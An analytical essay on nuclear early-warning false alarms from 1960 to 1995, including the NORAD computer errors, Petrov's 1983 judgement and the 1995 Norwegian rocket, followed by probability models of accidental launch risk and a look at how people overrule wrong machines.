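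Ten fighters took off anyway, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert.

The officers could not have spotted the error from their screens alone. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the display as an unmistakable all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos, which the software's designers had meant it to resemble. The officers could reject the warning because their command posts had direct lines from the sensors.

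According to the headline on evidence the National Security Archive later published, NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes, or with what NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart, that they had thought a false alarm very likely almost from the start. Both reassuring accounts came from people defending the system, so the six-minute figure deserves some caution.

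Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. People usually link Gates's story to the November alarm, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the start of that alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The story fits June 3, 1980 better. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, the number of missiles on the screens jumped in the same way, and Odom was on the conference call.

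### A faulty chip, May and June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending messages over them. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent computer chip apparently began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The first sign came on May 28, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980). Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's alternate command post saw different numbers of missiles at different times, while the screens at NORAD and in the Pentagon showed none.

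On June 3, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles. The duty controller then ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Soon the display showed incoming land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's screen showed missiles from submarines.

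Hart and Goldwater report that every command post judged the data false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD couldn't see the error because it had no display of what its computer was sending out.

The duty officer in the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming, but Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off, as one of the conference's standard precautions, and stayed in the air for several hours. The president's command aircraft had already taxied into position at its base near Washington.

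NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. It found the fault on the afternoon of June 6, when another false warning led some bomber crews to start their engines a second time. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the officers handled this warning without a threat assessment conference and that the president's aircraft didn't move.

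Even the chip's role is less certain than most accounts suggest. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD couldn't make the chip fail again in tests. Burr points out that the error did recur on June 6, and suggests that later attempts to reproduce it may have failed. The most useful repair didn't depend on knowing the cause. NORAD removed the space for the number of missiles from its routine messages, so a broken part could no longer make a line check look like an attack.

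### Five missiles from Montana, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A siren went off and the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. It then reported four more, but Petrov judged the alarm false.

There is little doubt about those events, but the cause of the alarm is an inference. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated where the satellite Cosmos 1382 was at the time. A straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a major missile field, would have continued to the sun. High clouds over the base, if there were any, could have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor. The Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep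 out stray light from the earth, but near the equinox that angle lined the sensor up with the reflection. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began to keep another satellite over the Atlantic to view the fields from a different direction, as one would expect if this explanation is right.

Accounts of what happened in the bunker come mostly from Petrov, who described it years later. He expected a real American attack to be massive, and reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists two further reasons he gave afterwards: he distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars detected nothing. His account also suggests that the General Staff was calling the bunker for information. He believed that the officers who later investigated him wanted a scapegoat, because otherwise they would have had to admit that the satellites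 had entered service too soon.

The radars can't have helped Petrov make his first judgement. A missile from Montana would have been in the air for almost half an hour, and the radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, so even in a real attack they would have shown nothing for the first ten minutes or more. He had to rely on the number of missiles reported and his opinion of the equipment, and radar could only confirm later that he was right.

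Nobody knows whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, because nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack. His bunker was near the bottom of the system. It sent its warnings to the main early-warning command centre, which was below the air defence command and the General Staff. No Soviet missiles are known to have gone on higher alert. Pavel Podvig, who helped work out the satellite's position, says that the standard Soviet and Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on home territory before firing. If he is right, a mistake by Petrov could have led to a launch only if several more people had accepted the warning and then fired despite the absence of explosions. If Blair's view of Soviet planning is right, Petrov's report mattered much more. Petrov made a good decision under pressure in either case.

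### A research rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. It was large and fast, and on Russian radar it resembled an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Norway had told more than 30 countries, including Russia, about the launch. The notice gave the place but not the exact time, which depended on the weather, and it never reached the radar operators.

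The accounts agree up to this point. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares Western and Russian versions of what happened next. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, said the next day that he had turned to his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his defence minister and generals. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. But officers at the radar station told the newspaper *Izvestia* that they had quickly seen the rocket heading towards Spitsbergen, away from Russia. David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* wrote that the alert level rose throughout Russia's strategic forces, while the former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov wrote that the alert reportedly never reached the crews at missile bases.

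Podvig thinks the alarm probably reached the early-warning command centre but is unlikely to have reached Yeltsin that day. He finds it plausible that officials staged the scene with the briefcase a day later, and he rates the incident's seriousness at three out of ten. Officials and the military had motives for exaggerating it. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's reputation as a military power, and the branches of the armed forces that ran the warning system were trying to stop a rival from taking it over. Podvig's version seems more likely, though the people he spoke to also had a reason to say their system had worked.

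### What exposed each alarm

The last two alarms on the list, both from the period of the NORAD failures, are the radar report that woke Odom in October 1979 and the Soviet training launches of March 1980.

| Alarm | Apparent cause | What exposed it | Who rejected it | Forces known to have moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Moonrise | No impact predictions followed | NORAD staff | None |
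| Moorestown, October 1962 | American test missile | Its track led away from the country | Radar crew | None |
| Oregon coast, October 1979 | Unclear, perhaps a falling rocket stage | Other radars saw nothing | Officers on the conference call | None |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test software | Satellites and radars saw nothing | Threat assessment conference | Ten fighters, president's command aircraft |
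| Kuril Islands, March 1980 | Soviet training launches | The missiles came down in Kamchatka | Threat assessment conference | None |
| May 28, 1980 | Faulty chip | Command posts saw different numbers | Command post staff | None |
| June 3, 1980 | Faulty chip | Sensors saw nothing, numbers made no sense | Command posts and NORAD's commander | Bomber crews, two command aircraft |
| June 6, 1980 | Faulty chip | Sensors saw nothing | NORAD | Bomber crews |
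| Moscow, September 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Too few missiles, later nothing on radar | Petrov | None |
| Norway, January 1995 | Research rocket | Its track led away from Russia | Radar and command-centre officers, probably | Disputed |

The Oregon alarm may not have been caused by a rocket body about to fall out of orbit, which is the usual explanation and the one Hart and Goldwater listed. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that this cause looked less and less probable, and that the software should have recognised such an object.

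The two-sensor rule did less to stop these false alarms than its reputation suggests. Only the Oregon alarm and the 1983 Soviet alarm clearly involved one kind of sensor indicating an attack when another kind could have shown otherwise. In the Oregon alarm, Odom mentioned that other radars had not detected an attack, but those were the same kind of sensor. In the Soviet alarm, radar could not have shown that the satellite warning was false until after Petrov had made up his mind.

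Sensor data was still decisive in most of the alarms. In November 1979 and June 1980 the computers gave false warnings while the sensors worked correctly, so officers needed a way to see the sensors' reports without going through the faulty equipment. In the Moorestown, Kuril and Norwegian cases the missiles or rockets were real, so a second sensor would only have confirmed the launch. A few more minutes of tracking helped, but officers would have had trouble getting that time if the launch had been close enough and the track more ambiguous.

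Reviewers' judgement of whether an attack was plausible settled one alarm, in 1983, and contributed to the decision on June 3, 1980. This safeguard is weaker than Petrov's success suggests, because it depends on what the reviewer believes an attack would look like. Petrov reasoned that five missiles were too few to be an attack. The same reasoning would have made the November 1979 alarm more convincing, because the display showed a massive attack. In 1995, Russian officers had reason to take even a single missile seriously because, according to the Russian press, the military thought an enemy might begin a war by exploding one warhead at high altitude to blind Russia's radars.

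No record shows anybody rejecting an alarm because relations were good. Officers dismissed the Moorestown alarm at the height of the Cuban crisis, and Petrov dismissed his at another very tense time. Chatham House, a British policy institute, still concludes from the 1983 and 1995 cases that friendlier relations keep uncertainty at a tolerable level. That is plausible, but the effect would be hard to find in the records. If Blair was right that a crisis could take the place of a second sensor, then in calm times a false signal had nothing to back it up, and officers could reject it without mentioning good relations.

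The false missile warning sent to phones in Hawaii in January 2018 was a different kind of mistake. It frightened the public but, as Gulf News notes, didn't reach the military chain of command or the people who could order a response.

### Precautions that other countries can see

In the American computer alarms, officers quickly doubted the warnings, but the military took precautions anyway. Fighters took off in November 1979 although officers had noticed contradictions within a minute. Bomber crews started their engines on June 3 after NORAD had said that it could see no missiles. Strategic Air Command's rules required the duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of attack, because the bombers might not escape if their crews waited for certainty. After June 6, the officer had to wait, under most conditions, for NORAD to express some confidence in the warning or for data directly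 from the sensors.

Such steps are easy to reverse, and Hart and Goldwater considered them prudent. But the steps also give the other side new evidence to interpret. Reporters asked Pentagon officials in 1980 whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert, raise their own alert level and start a chain reaction. An unnamed official couldn't rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Press reports that America's leaders hadn't known about the alarm especially worried him. Carter's government answered that its forces were under reliable control and called Brezhnev's message inaccurate and unacceptable.

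### Were the human safeguards good enough?

Brown concluded from the November alarm that the warning system was fundamentally sound. Equipment and procedures had failed, but several independent data paths had let people find the mistake before it spread. In June 1980, after the chip alarms, he warned Carter that some unrelated fault might cause another false alert. According to Time, he also assured Carter that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information.

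Hart and Goldwater largely agreed. They wrote that the machines failed on June 3 and 6 but people judged the data correctly, and that the country was in no way close to nuclear war.

Sagan reads the same events as evidence against this confidence. He calls them "normal accidents", meaning failures that are bound to happen in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Safeguards are part of the same system and can fail with it. A false alarm might also have been more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Sagan argues that officials missed these risks because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician, fixed that one problem, and convinced themselves the system was foolproof.

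Events in the months after November 1979 support much of his case. Brown told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, test data twice entered the system as real, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes. On March 5 a computer at a new radar station mistook a simulated target for a real one. On March 6 an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for its tests, but officials had refused for lack of money. It got one in September 1980, after the June alarms.

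The official report on the emergency radars of 1962 is an even clearer example of failure to learn. It mentioned no serious false warnings and recommended using the same arrangement in another crisis, but Sagan found at least three false warnings in the logbooks. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suggests that many mishaps remain unknown because people wanted to protect themselves and their units. If the investigation of Petrov went as he described, it can't have encouraged Soviet officers to report faults.

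But organisations did learn to prevent or contain the failure they had just seen, although the next false alarm usually had a different cause. NORAD ran its March 1980 tests with a general watching. For the second test, it also gave everyone involved 72 hours' notice and kept a voice line open. In both cases staff recognised the error at once and no forces moved. In June, NORAD sent up no fighters. Sagan himself credits the Air Force with learning quickly after the Titan II launch in 1962.

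Sagan's argument about risk is therefore stronger than Brown's, though Brown described what had happened fairly. Trained people with direct access to the sensors quickly caught the computer errors, but that doesn't justify saying "no chance". Brown's human safeguard depended partly on how the equipment was wired, since an officer in Nebraska could overrule NORAD's computer only because another display didn't depend on it. If a fault had affected both displays, the officer would have had no independent reading to check against. Brown also seems to have been less relaxed than "no chance" implies, because he told Carter that year that he considered the situation "very serious".

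### What a record of averted disasters can show

Every case here ended safely, but that doesn't justify much confidence that the chance of disaster was small each time. Suppose every serious false alarm has the same chance *p* of leading to nuclear war, independently of the others. The chance that *n* alarms all end safely is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-ten chance of war each time, ten alarms would all end safely 35 percent of the time. Even with a one-in-four chance, they would all end safely about 6 percent of the time.

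More cases would narrow the range. With 60 comparable alarms, a one-in-20 risk per alarm would leave a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, while a one-in-100 risk would leave one 55 percent of the time. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett collected 60 historical incidents in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018), but many were crises or accidents, not false warnings. They chose not to estimate how close each had come to war because specialists on the same events disagree completely. Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none had since the Second World War.

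The record also has a bias that more cases can't remove. If a false alarm had started a full-scale nuclear war, there might be no one left to compile a list of false alarms. Survivors will tend to find a clean record whether the risk was high or low, so that record is weaker evidence of low risk than the calculation suggests. How much weaker depends on how destructive the war would have been. Historians would have survived a smaller nuclear exchange and written about it, so the lack of any such account is evidence that false alarms rarely lead to one.

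The cases are better evidence about how alarms go wrong and which checks can catch them than about the probability of war. They show, for example, that NORAD should have had a screen showing its own outgoing messages and that radar crews should be told about test launches.

The alarms on record are poor evidence of the reviewers' skill, because all of them were false. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right all ten times. Nobody has had to recognise a real nuclear missile attack, so we can't tell from these cases how often careful reviewers would reject a true warning. Hart and Goldwater worried about this in 1980. They noticed an air of confusion at the command posts after the officers had decided that the data was wrong, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first.

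## When an alarm sounds, how likely is a real attack?

How far an officer should believe an alarm depends partly on how often the system gives false alarms and partly on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. No country with a warning system has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so nobody can measure how likely one is. Some figures for false alarms exist, but they are old.

### What the American counts include

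Marsh obtained NORAD's own count of assessment conferences for seven years:

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
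| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

That averages about seven routine conferences a day, nearly three a week on a possible threat, and less than one threat assessment conference a year. No warning led to a missile attack conference.

Hart and Goldwater, whose figures for 1979 match Marsh's, explain that the routine conferences dealt with events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, or with a sensor that might give odd readings because somebody had changed its position or settings. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that a computer or a piece of communications equipment might also send out wrong information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980. The table doesn't list these errors separately.

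A more alarming number comes from the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group. It counted 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 to 1984, more than 5 percent of them serious enough to need a second look. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article about launch on warning, cites the figure. Most of these seem to have been routine calls, so "false indications of missile attack" describes them poorly. The count is compatible with Marsh's table, which has 17,796 routine conferences and 999 conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1983. If the Center counted only routine conferences, 2,988 remain for 1984, slightly fewer than the year before. If it counted both kinds, 1,989 remain, which is also within the usual range. The "second look" probably means the possible-threat conferences, since 999 is 5.6 percent of Marsh's routine total.

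The threat assessment conferences matter most to anybody deciding whether to fire, but the six conferences are only a rough count of serious false alarms. The count includes one about the real Soviet missiles from the Kuril Islands, a site where launches were "not unusual", according to Odom (1980) in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. It leaves out the false warning of June 6, 1980, which officers handled without such a conference.

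The trend is also hard to interpret. Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold while threat assessment conferences stopped. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs of Staff for holding a conference. Meanwhile, NORAD had become stricter about moving on to a threat assessment conference. By the time she wrote, if the crew at the sensor site saw nothing on their display, NORAD's commander would probably look for a computer fault before calling more senior people. The absence of threat assessment conferences after 1980 may reflect this change as much as better equipment.

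No comparable current figures are public. Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2013 that NORAD had chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Today's rates could be higher or lower than the old ones. Sensors and computers have improved, but the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, points out that false alarms have been more common when a warning system is new. That is a reason to worry about China's system, and perhaps about each new generation of American satellites.

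### From a count to a probability

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the false-alarm rate with the prior likelihood of an attack. If *A* stands for an attack and *W* for a warning, then

P(*A* | *W*) = P(*W* | *A*) P(*A*) / [P(*W* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*W* | not *A*) P(not *A*)]

The left-hand side is the probability of an attack given a warning. On the right, the numerator covers true warnings and the denominator covers all warnings, true and false. When both kinds are rare, one can divide the expected number of true warnings in some period by the expected number of all warnings in the same period.

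This example assumes that a warning system raises six serious false alarms every seven years, which was NORAD's rate of threat assessment conferences. It also assumes that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and that attacks come once a century. The attack rate is only a guess. An average year then has 0.0099 true alarms and 0.857 false ones, so the chance that a particular alarm is real is 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.857), or about 1 percent. The chance is this low, even though the system detects almost every attack, because false alarms are nearly 90 times as frequent as attacks.

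Suppose the same warning system is operating during a two-week crisis that has a 5 percent chance of leading to an attack within that period. The expected number of true alarms is 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.0495. The expected number of false alarms is 0.857 × 14/365, or about 0.033. An alarm during the crisis is therefore real about 60 percent of the time, although the equipment is the same and the display may look identical.

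The answer depends heavily on the estimated chance of an attack during the crisis. If that chance is 1 percent instead of 5, an alarm is real 23 percent of the time, and if it is 20 percent, an alarm is real 86 percent of the time. Advisers on the same call could easily disagree by that much. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are no more frequent in a crisis than at other times. If the other side were moving its forces and testing more missiles, or if American crews had made their sensors more sensitive, there would be more false alarms, and any given alarm would be less likely to be real.

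The probability depends just as much on the level of alarm. NORAD held about 143 conferences a year on possible threats, so it would expect five or six during the two-week crisis even without an attack. The chance that a given conference concerned a real attack would be under 1 percent. The 60 percent figure applies only to an alarm that has survived the first round of checks.

Better equipment is worth having because it reduces false alarms, but it also gives officers stronger statistical grounds for believing any false alarm that does occur in a crisis. If engineers cut serious false alarms to one every 20 years, and the other assumptions above still held, an alarm during the crisis would be real 96 percent of the time.

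### How much a second sensor helps

Suppose the chance of a real attack is 60 percent after the first alarm, or odds of about 1.5 to 1. A second sensor, independent of whatever raised the alarm, is right 95 percent of the time whether or not there is an attack. It is therefore 19 times as likely to report missiles in a real attack as in a false alarm (0.95 / 0.05). If it reports missiles, the odds are multiplied by 19 to nearly 29 to 1, which is a chance of about 97 percent. If it detects nothing, the odds are divided by 19, and the chance of a real attack falls to about 7 percent.

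Confirmation is less convincing in peacetime. If the chance of a real attack starts at 1 percent, confirmation raises it only to 18 percent, so more than four out of five confirmed alarms would still be false. A sensor that errs one time in 20 is not accurate enough to overcome such a low starting probability.

All of this depends on the second sensor being independent, which it isn't if a fault in a shared computer can produce both the alarm and the confirmation. Computer errors caused two of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980.

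To see the effect, let *s* be the share of false alarms that come from shared faults. Assume that a shared fault always produces a false confirmation and that the second sensor wrongly confirms 5 percent of other false alarms. The chance of a false confirmation is then *s* + 0.05(1 − *s*), and the crisis example works out as follows:

| Share of false alarms from shared faults | Chance of a real attack after confirmation |
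|---|---|
| None | 97 percent |
| One in ten | 91 percent |
| Half | 73 percent |
| All | 59 percent |

When half the false alarms come from shared faults, confirmation by a second sensor raises the officer's estimate of the chance of a real attack from 60 percent to only 73 percent. When all of them do, confirmation is worthless and even lowers the estimate slightly, because the second sensor misses some real attacks but always confirms a shared fault. A more accurate second sensor would help little unless its data also reached the officer by a separate route.

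The other problem that a second sensor can't solve is a real missile that isn't part of a nuclear attack. *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a later paper by Barrett for RAND, gives an example. If the United States fired a long-range missile with a conventional warhead, Russian satellites could detect its exhaust and Russian radars could track it. More accurate sensors would only make everyone surer that the missile was real.

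Bayes' rule also shows why international tension should not substitute for a sensor, as Blair said it did at NORAD. Barrett and colleagues compare strategic intelligence to a prior, the probability of attack that someone assigns before the alarm. In the example, the crisis raised the prior to 5 percent, and one sensor then raised the probability to 60 percent. Under the formula Blair describes, that would justify a "high confidence" assessment, despite a 40 percent chance that there was no attack. Treating the crisis as a radar detection as well would count it twice, raising the probability to 97 percent without any new observation.

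### Where to set the alarm

Hart and Goldwater write that the satellites must be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming the crews with irrelevant data, and they call this balance "a continuing problem". NORAD kept the sensors sensitive and relied mostly on people to reject false alarms, which is why it held thousands of conferences but escalated so few of them.

How much evidence a person should require depends on what people will do in response to the alarm. Let *F* be the harm from acting on a false alarm, *M* the harm from failing to act on a true one, and *p* the probability that the alarm is real. Acting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). The probability must therefore be above 1 percent if failing to act would do 99 times as much harm as acting needlessly, and above 99 percent if the reverse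 is true.

Soldiers within range of a short-range missile lose a few minutes if they take cover for a false alarm, but a late warning could kill them. This is the reason for the "assured" warning they receive, and the procedures that Hayes quotes from Strategic Instruction 534-16 follow the same reasoning. In peacetime, an operator has to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a missile report. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce that to one. If a report proves false, the unit sends a cancellation and tells everybody on the conference call. A missed missile counts as "mission failure", so the commanders would fairly clearly rather send a false report than miss a missile.

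Having bomber crews start their engines is similar, since it does little harm and is easy to undo, at least if the other side doesn't react. Launching missiles is the opposite extreme. *F* is now a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. *M* is the difference between firing at once and firing later with whatever survives, which is much smaller for a country with submarines at sea. The required probability must then be close to certainty. In the crisis example, 60 percent would be far too low, and 97 percent probably would be too.

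This is the argument for requiring strategic warning, but not regional warning, to be "unambiguous." But both kinds begin with the same infrared satellites and the same main ground station, which sends regional reports over one network and strategic reports over another. Hayes warns that poor data or a technical fault at the source could affect both. An error that has little consequence for a regional commander might therefore also appear in the reports that go to the president.

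### When the deadline comes first

The calculations so far assume that officers judge an alarm only once. In practice, they keep investigating until they have explained it or run out of time. Linn Sennott, a mathematician, and Brian Crissey, a computer scientist, modelled this process in 1984. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott's *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986) applied the approach to a superpower crisis.

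In models of this kind, conferences begin at random and each takes a random time to resolve. If these times follow an exponential distribution with an average of *y* minutes, the chance that a conference is still going at the end of a decision window of *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*). Barrett and colleagues, drawing on this work, take 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of *y*. About one conference in 300 would then run past a 20-minute window, about one in 17 past a ten-minute window, and about two in five past a three-minute window.

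These chances add up over a crisis. At the 1983 rate of 255 possible-threat conferences a year, NORAD would hold about 21 in a 30-day crisis. The chance that at least one would run past the deadline is about 7 percent with a 20-minute window and 70 percent with a 10-minute window.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. They also found evidence that both governments expected a serious crisis to force them into that posture, because otherwise they would have almost no time to decide.

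Marsh had already objected to the 1984 version, in which Sennott and Crissey counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, even though NORAD resolved most of these by its usual procedures without a decision from anyone senior. Marsh uses the term only when a display shows nonexistent missiles heading for defended territory and is serious enough to prompt a threat assessment conference before anyone has confirmed the threat. Her definition gives six false alarms in seven years, compared with 999 under theirs. She also complained that their model made retaliation automatic once time ran out, leaving the people involved no say.

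Marsh is right about the label, but her objection to it weakens the model less than she suggests. Sennott and Crissey needed only a few conferences to last too long, and a large number of harmless ones would include a few that were hard to resolve. Marsh's point about retaliation is stronger, because a president who reaches the deadline with an unexplained alarm can still decline to fire. The model still describes a serious danger, but its 50 percent is best read as the chance that a president would face that choice at some point in a long crisis.

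The exponential distribution is another weak assumption, and Barrett and colleagues say it needs checking against real data. It implies that a conference that has lasted ten minutes is no closer to an answer than one that has just begun. Yet radars come into range during those ten minutes and predicted impacts fail to happen, so long conferences should be rarer than the formula implies. But an alarm that nobody can explain quickly may be unusually confusing, which would make long conferences more common. Without NORAD's records, it is impossible to say which effect is larger.

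### A war every year, or every 19,000 years

Marsh made her own estimate of the expected wait for an accidental war, using her narrower definitions of the two launch policies. Under "launch on warning", a warning from one kind of sensor is enough for a launch. She assumes one serious false alarm a year, dividing six alarms by six years, although her table covers seven. If the president always fired, the expected wait could be as short as one year. She calls this a lower bound because the alarm would have to last long enough to persuade a president who had only a low-confidence assessment.

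Under "launch under attack", the president waits for two kinds of sensor to report an attack, so an accidental launch would require two overlapping false alarms. Marsh assumes a 30-minute flight and a three-minute launch for land-based missiles, so the second false alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. If false alarms arrive independently at a rate λ, the chance of another within *k* minutes is 1 − e^(−λ*k*), or roughly λ*k* when λ*k* is small. At one false alarm a year, this chance is 27/525,600, or about 0.00005. From this, Marsh calculates an expected wait of 19,467 years for an overlap. For submarine missiles, the second alarm must begin within nine minutes, and the wait is 58,400 years. She concludes that the United States will probably never launch by accident under this policy.

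Marsh regards these waits as minimums because her calculation lets any two false alarms coincide, even two from the same kind of sensor. But they are minimums only if the alarms are independent. If one false alarm in 100 came from a fault that made both kinds of sensor appear to report an attack, the wait would fall from 19,467 years to about 100. A president might still refuse to fire, but the safety margin in Marsh's result comes almost entirely from assuming independence, which the computer errors of 1979 and 1980 had already made doubtful.

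### The 2013 fault tree

Barrett and colleagues tried to include crises, calm periods and leaders' decisions in a single estimate. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident. The event at the top of their tree is a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false alarm.

Three kinds of event can lead there. One is a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference. Another is a lesser alarm that nobody manages to explain in time during a crisis. The third is a nuclear attack by terrorists that looks like an attack by the other country. In each case more has to go wrong before anybody fires, since officers must pass the alarm up to the national leader and the leader must order a launch. The annual rate of mistaken launches is

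*x* = Σᵢ *xᵢ* Πⱼ *pᵢⱼ*

Here *xᵢ* is the number of alarms of type *i* per year, and each *pᵢⱼ* is the probability of one of the further conditions that must be met for such an alarm to lead to a launch. The formula multiplies the terms along each branch of the tree and then adds the results. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*xt*).

| Main input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
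| Threat assessment conferences a year | None (four chances in seven) or two (three in seven) | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Possible-threat conferences a year | One of seven values from 43 to 255 | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | Most likely 2 percent, at most 6 | Cold War history |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that a leader fires on a top-level false alarm in calm times | One in three on average | One case, Norway in 1995 |
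| The same in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100 percent | No cases |

The researchers ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The median chance of a mistaken launch was 0.9 percent a year, and the mean was 2 percent. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. In a second version, which assumed that leaders never believe an alarm in calm times, the median dropped to 0.3 percent. Ordinary false alarms contributed far more to the risk than terrorism did. A longer decision window also reduced the risk substantially. If both countries kept their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that their missiles took as long to arrive as land-based ones, the median fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent.

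Simple averages show where the calm-period risk comes from. Two countries with NORAD's old rate would have had about 63 serious false alarms in the 37 years that the model covers. For something that has never happened in *n* opportunities, the researchers use a probability that averages 1/(*n* + 2), so the chance that officers pass a serious alarm up to the leader is about one in 65. Multiplying 1.7 alarms a year by 1/65 and by the one-in-three chance that the leader fires gives about 0.9 percent a year, roughly half the model's mean.

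The number of false alarms almost cancels out of this calculation. Half as many alarms means half as many chances for a mistake, but also half as many past alarms as evidence that officers usually stop them, so the answer stays close to 1/37 × 1/3. Barrett and colleagues noticed a milder form of this effect in the full model, where cutting false alarms reduced the risk by less than expected. The effect comes from the statistical method and isn't evidence that fewer false alarms wouldn't help. The estimate for calm periods therefore depends less on NORAD's data than it appears to, and more on the length of the record and a guess about leaders.

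The guess about how likely a leader is to fire is the weakest part of the model. It first assumes that every probability of firing is equally likely, which averages one in two, then lowers that to one in three because Boris Yeltsin didn't fire in 1995. If Podvig is right that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, there is no case to count and the average goes back up to one in two, even though the history would be less dangerous. The model also seems to treat the 1995 Norwegian alarm inconsistently, since it counts the alarm as having reached a leader in one step but not in the step that estimates how often alarms do so.

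Barrett and colleagues acknowledge most of the other problems. They assume that the Russian system works like the American one and that false-alarm rates haven't changed much since 1983. They also treat the timing of alarms as random, which rules out, for example, terrorists choosing to strike during a crisis. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and overall trends than to particular values.

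The historical record doesn't settle much either. The researchers calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch would justify rejecting, with 95 percent confidence, an annual risk above 8 percent. That doesn't rule out any of their central range, which runs from negligible to alarming. Their median is close to an earlier estimate by the cryptographer Martin Hellman, who put the risk of deterrence failing for any reason at around 1 percent a year. This agreement provides less support than it seems to, because the model takes its crisis rate from him. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman also values such models because they can reveal routes to nuclear war that people would otherwise overlook.

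The 2013 model is more useful for that purpose than for its headline number. In tests of the model, the uncertainties that most affected the result were the time available to decide, the yearly number of serious alarms, whether the apparent attack came from silos or submarines, and the chance that a leader would fire. NORAD could narrow the uncertainty about alarms by publishing its records, but alarm counts can't show how a leader would respond to an alarm that subordinates had been unable to dismiss.

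## Do people overrule a warning system that is wrong?

The people who judged the known false alarms between 1960 and 1995 rejected every one of them. But in laboratory experiments, people quite often follow a machine that is wrong, even when the correct reading is on the screen, and they sometimes ignore a machine that is right.

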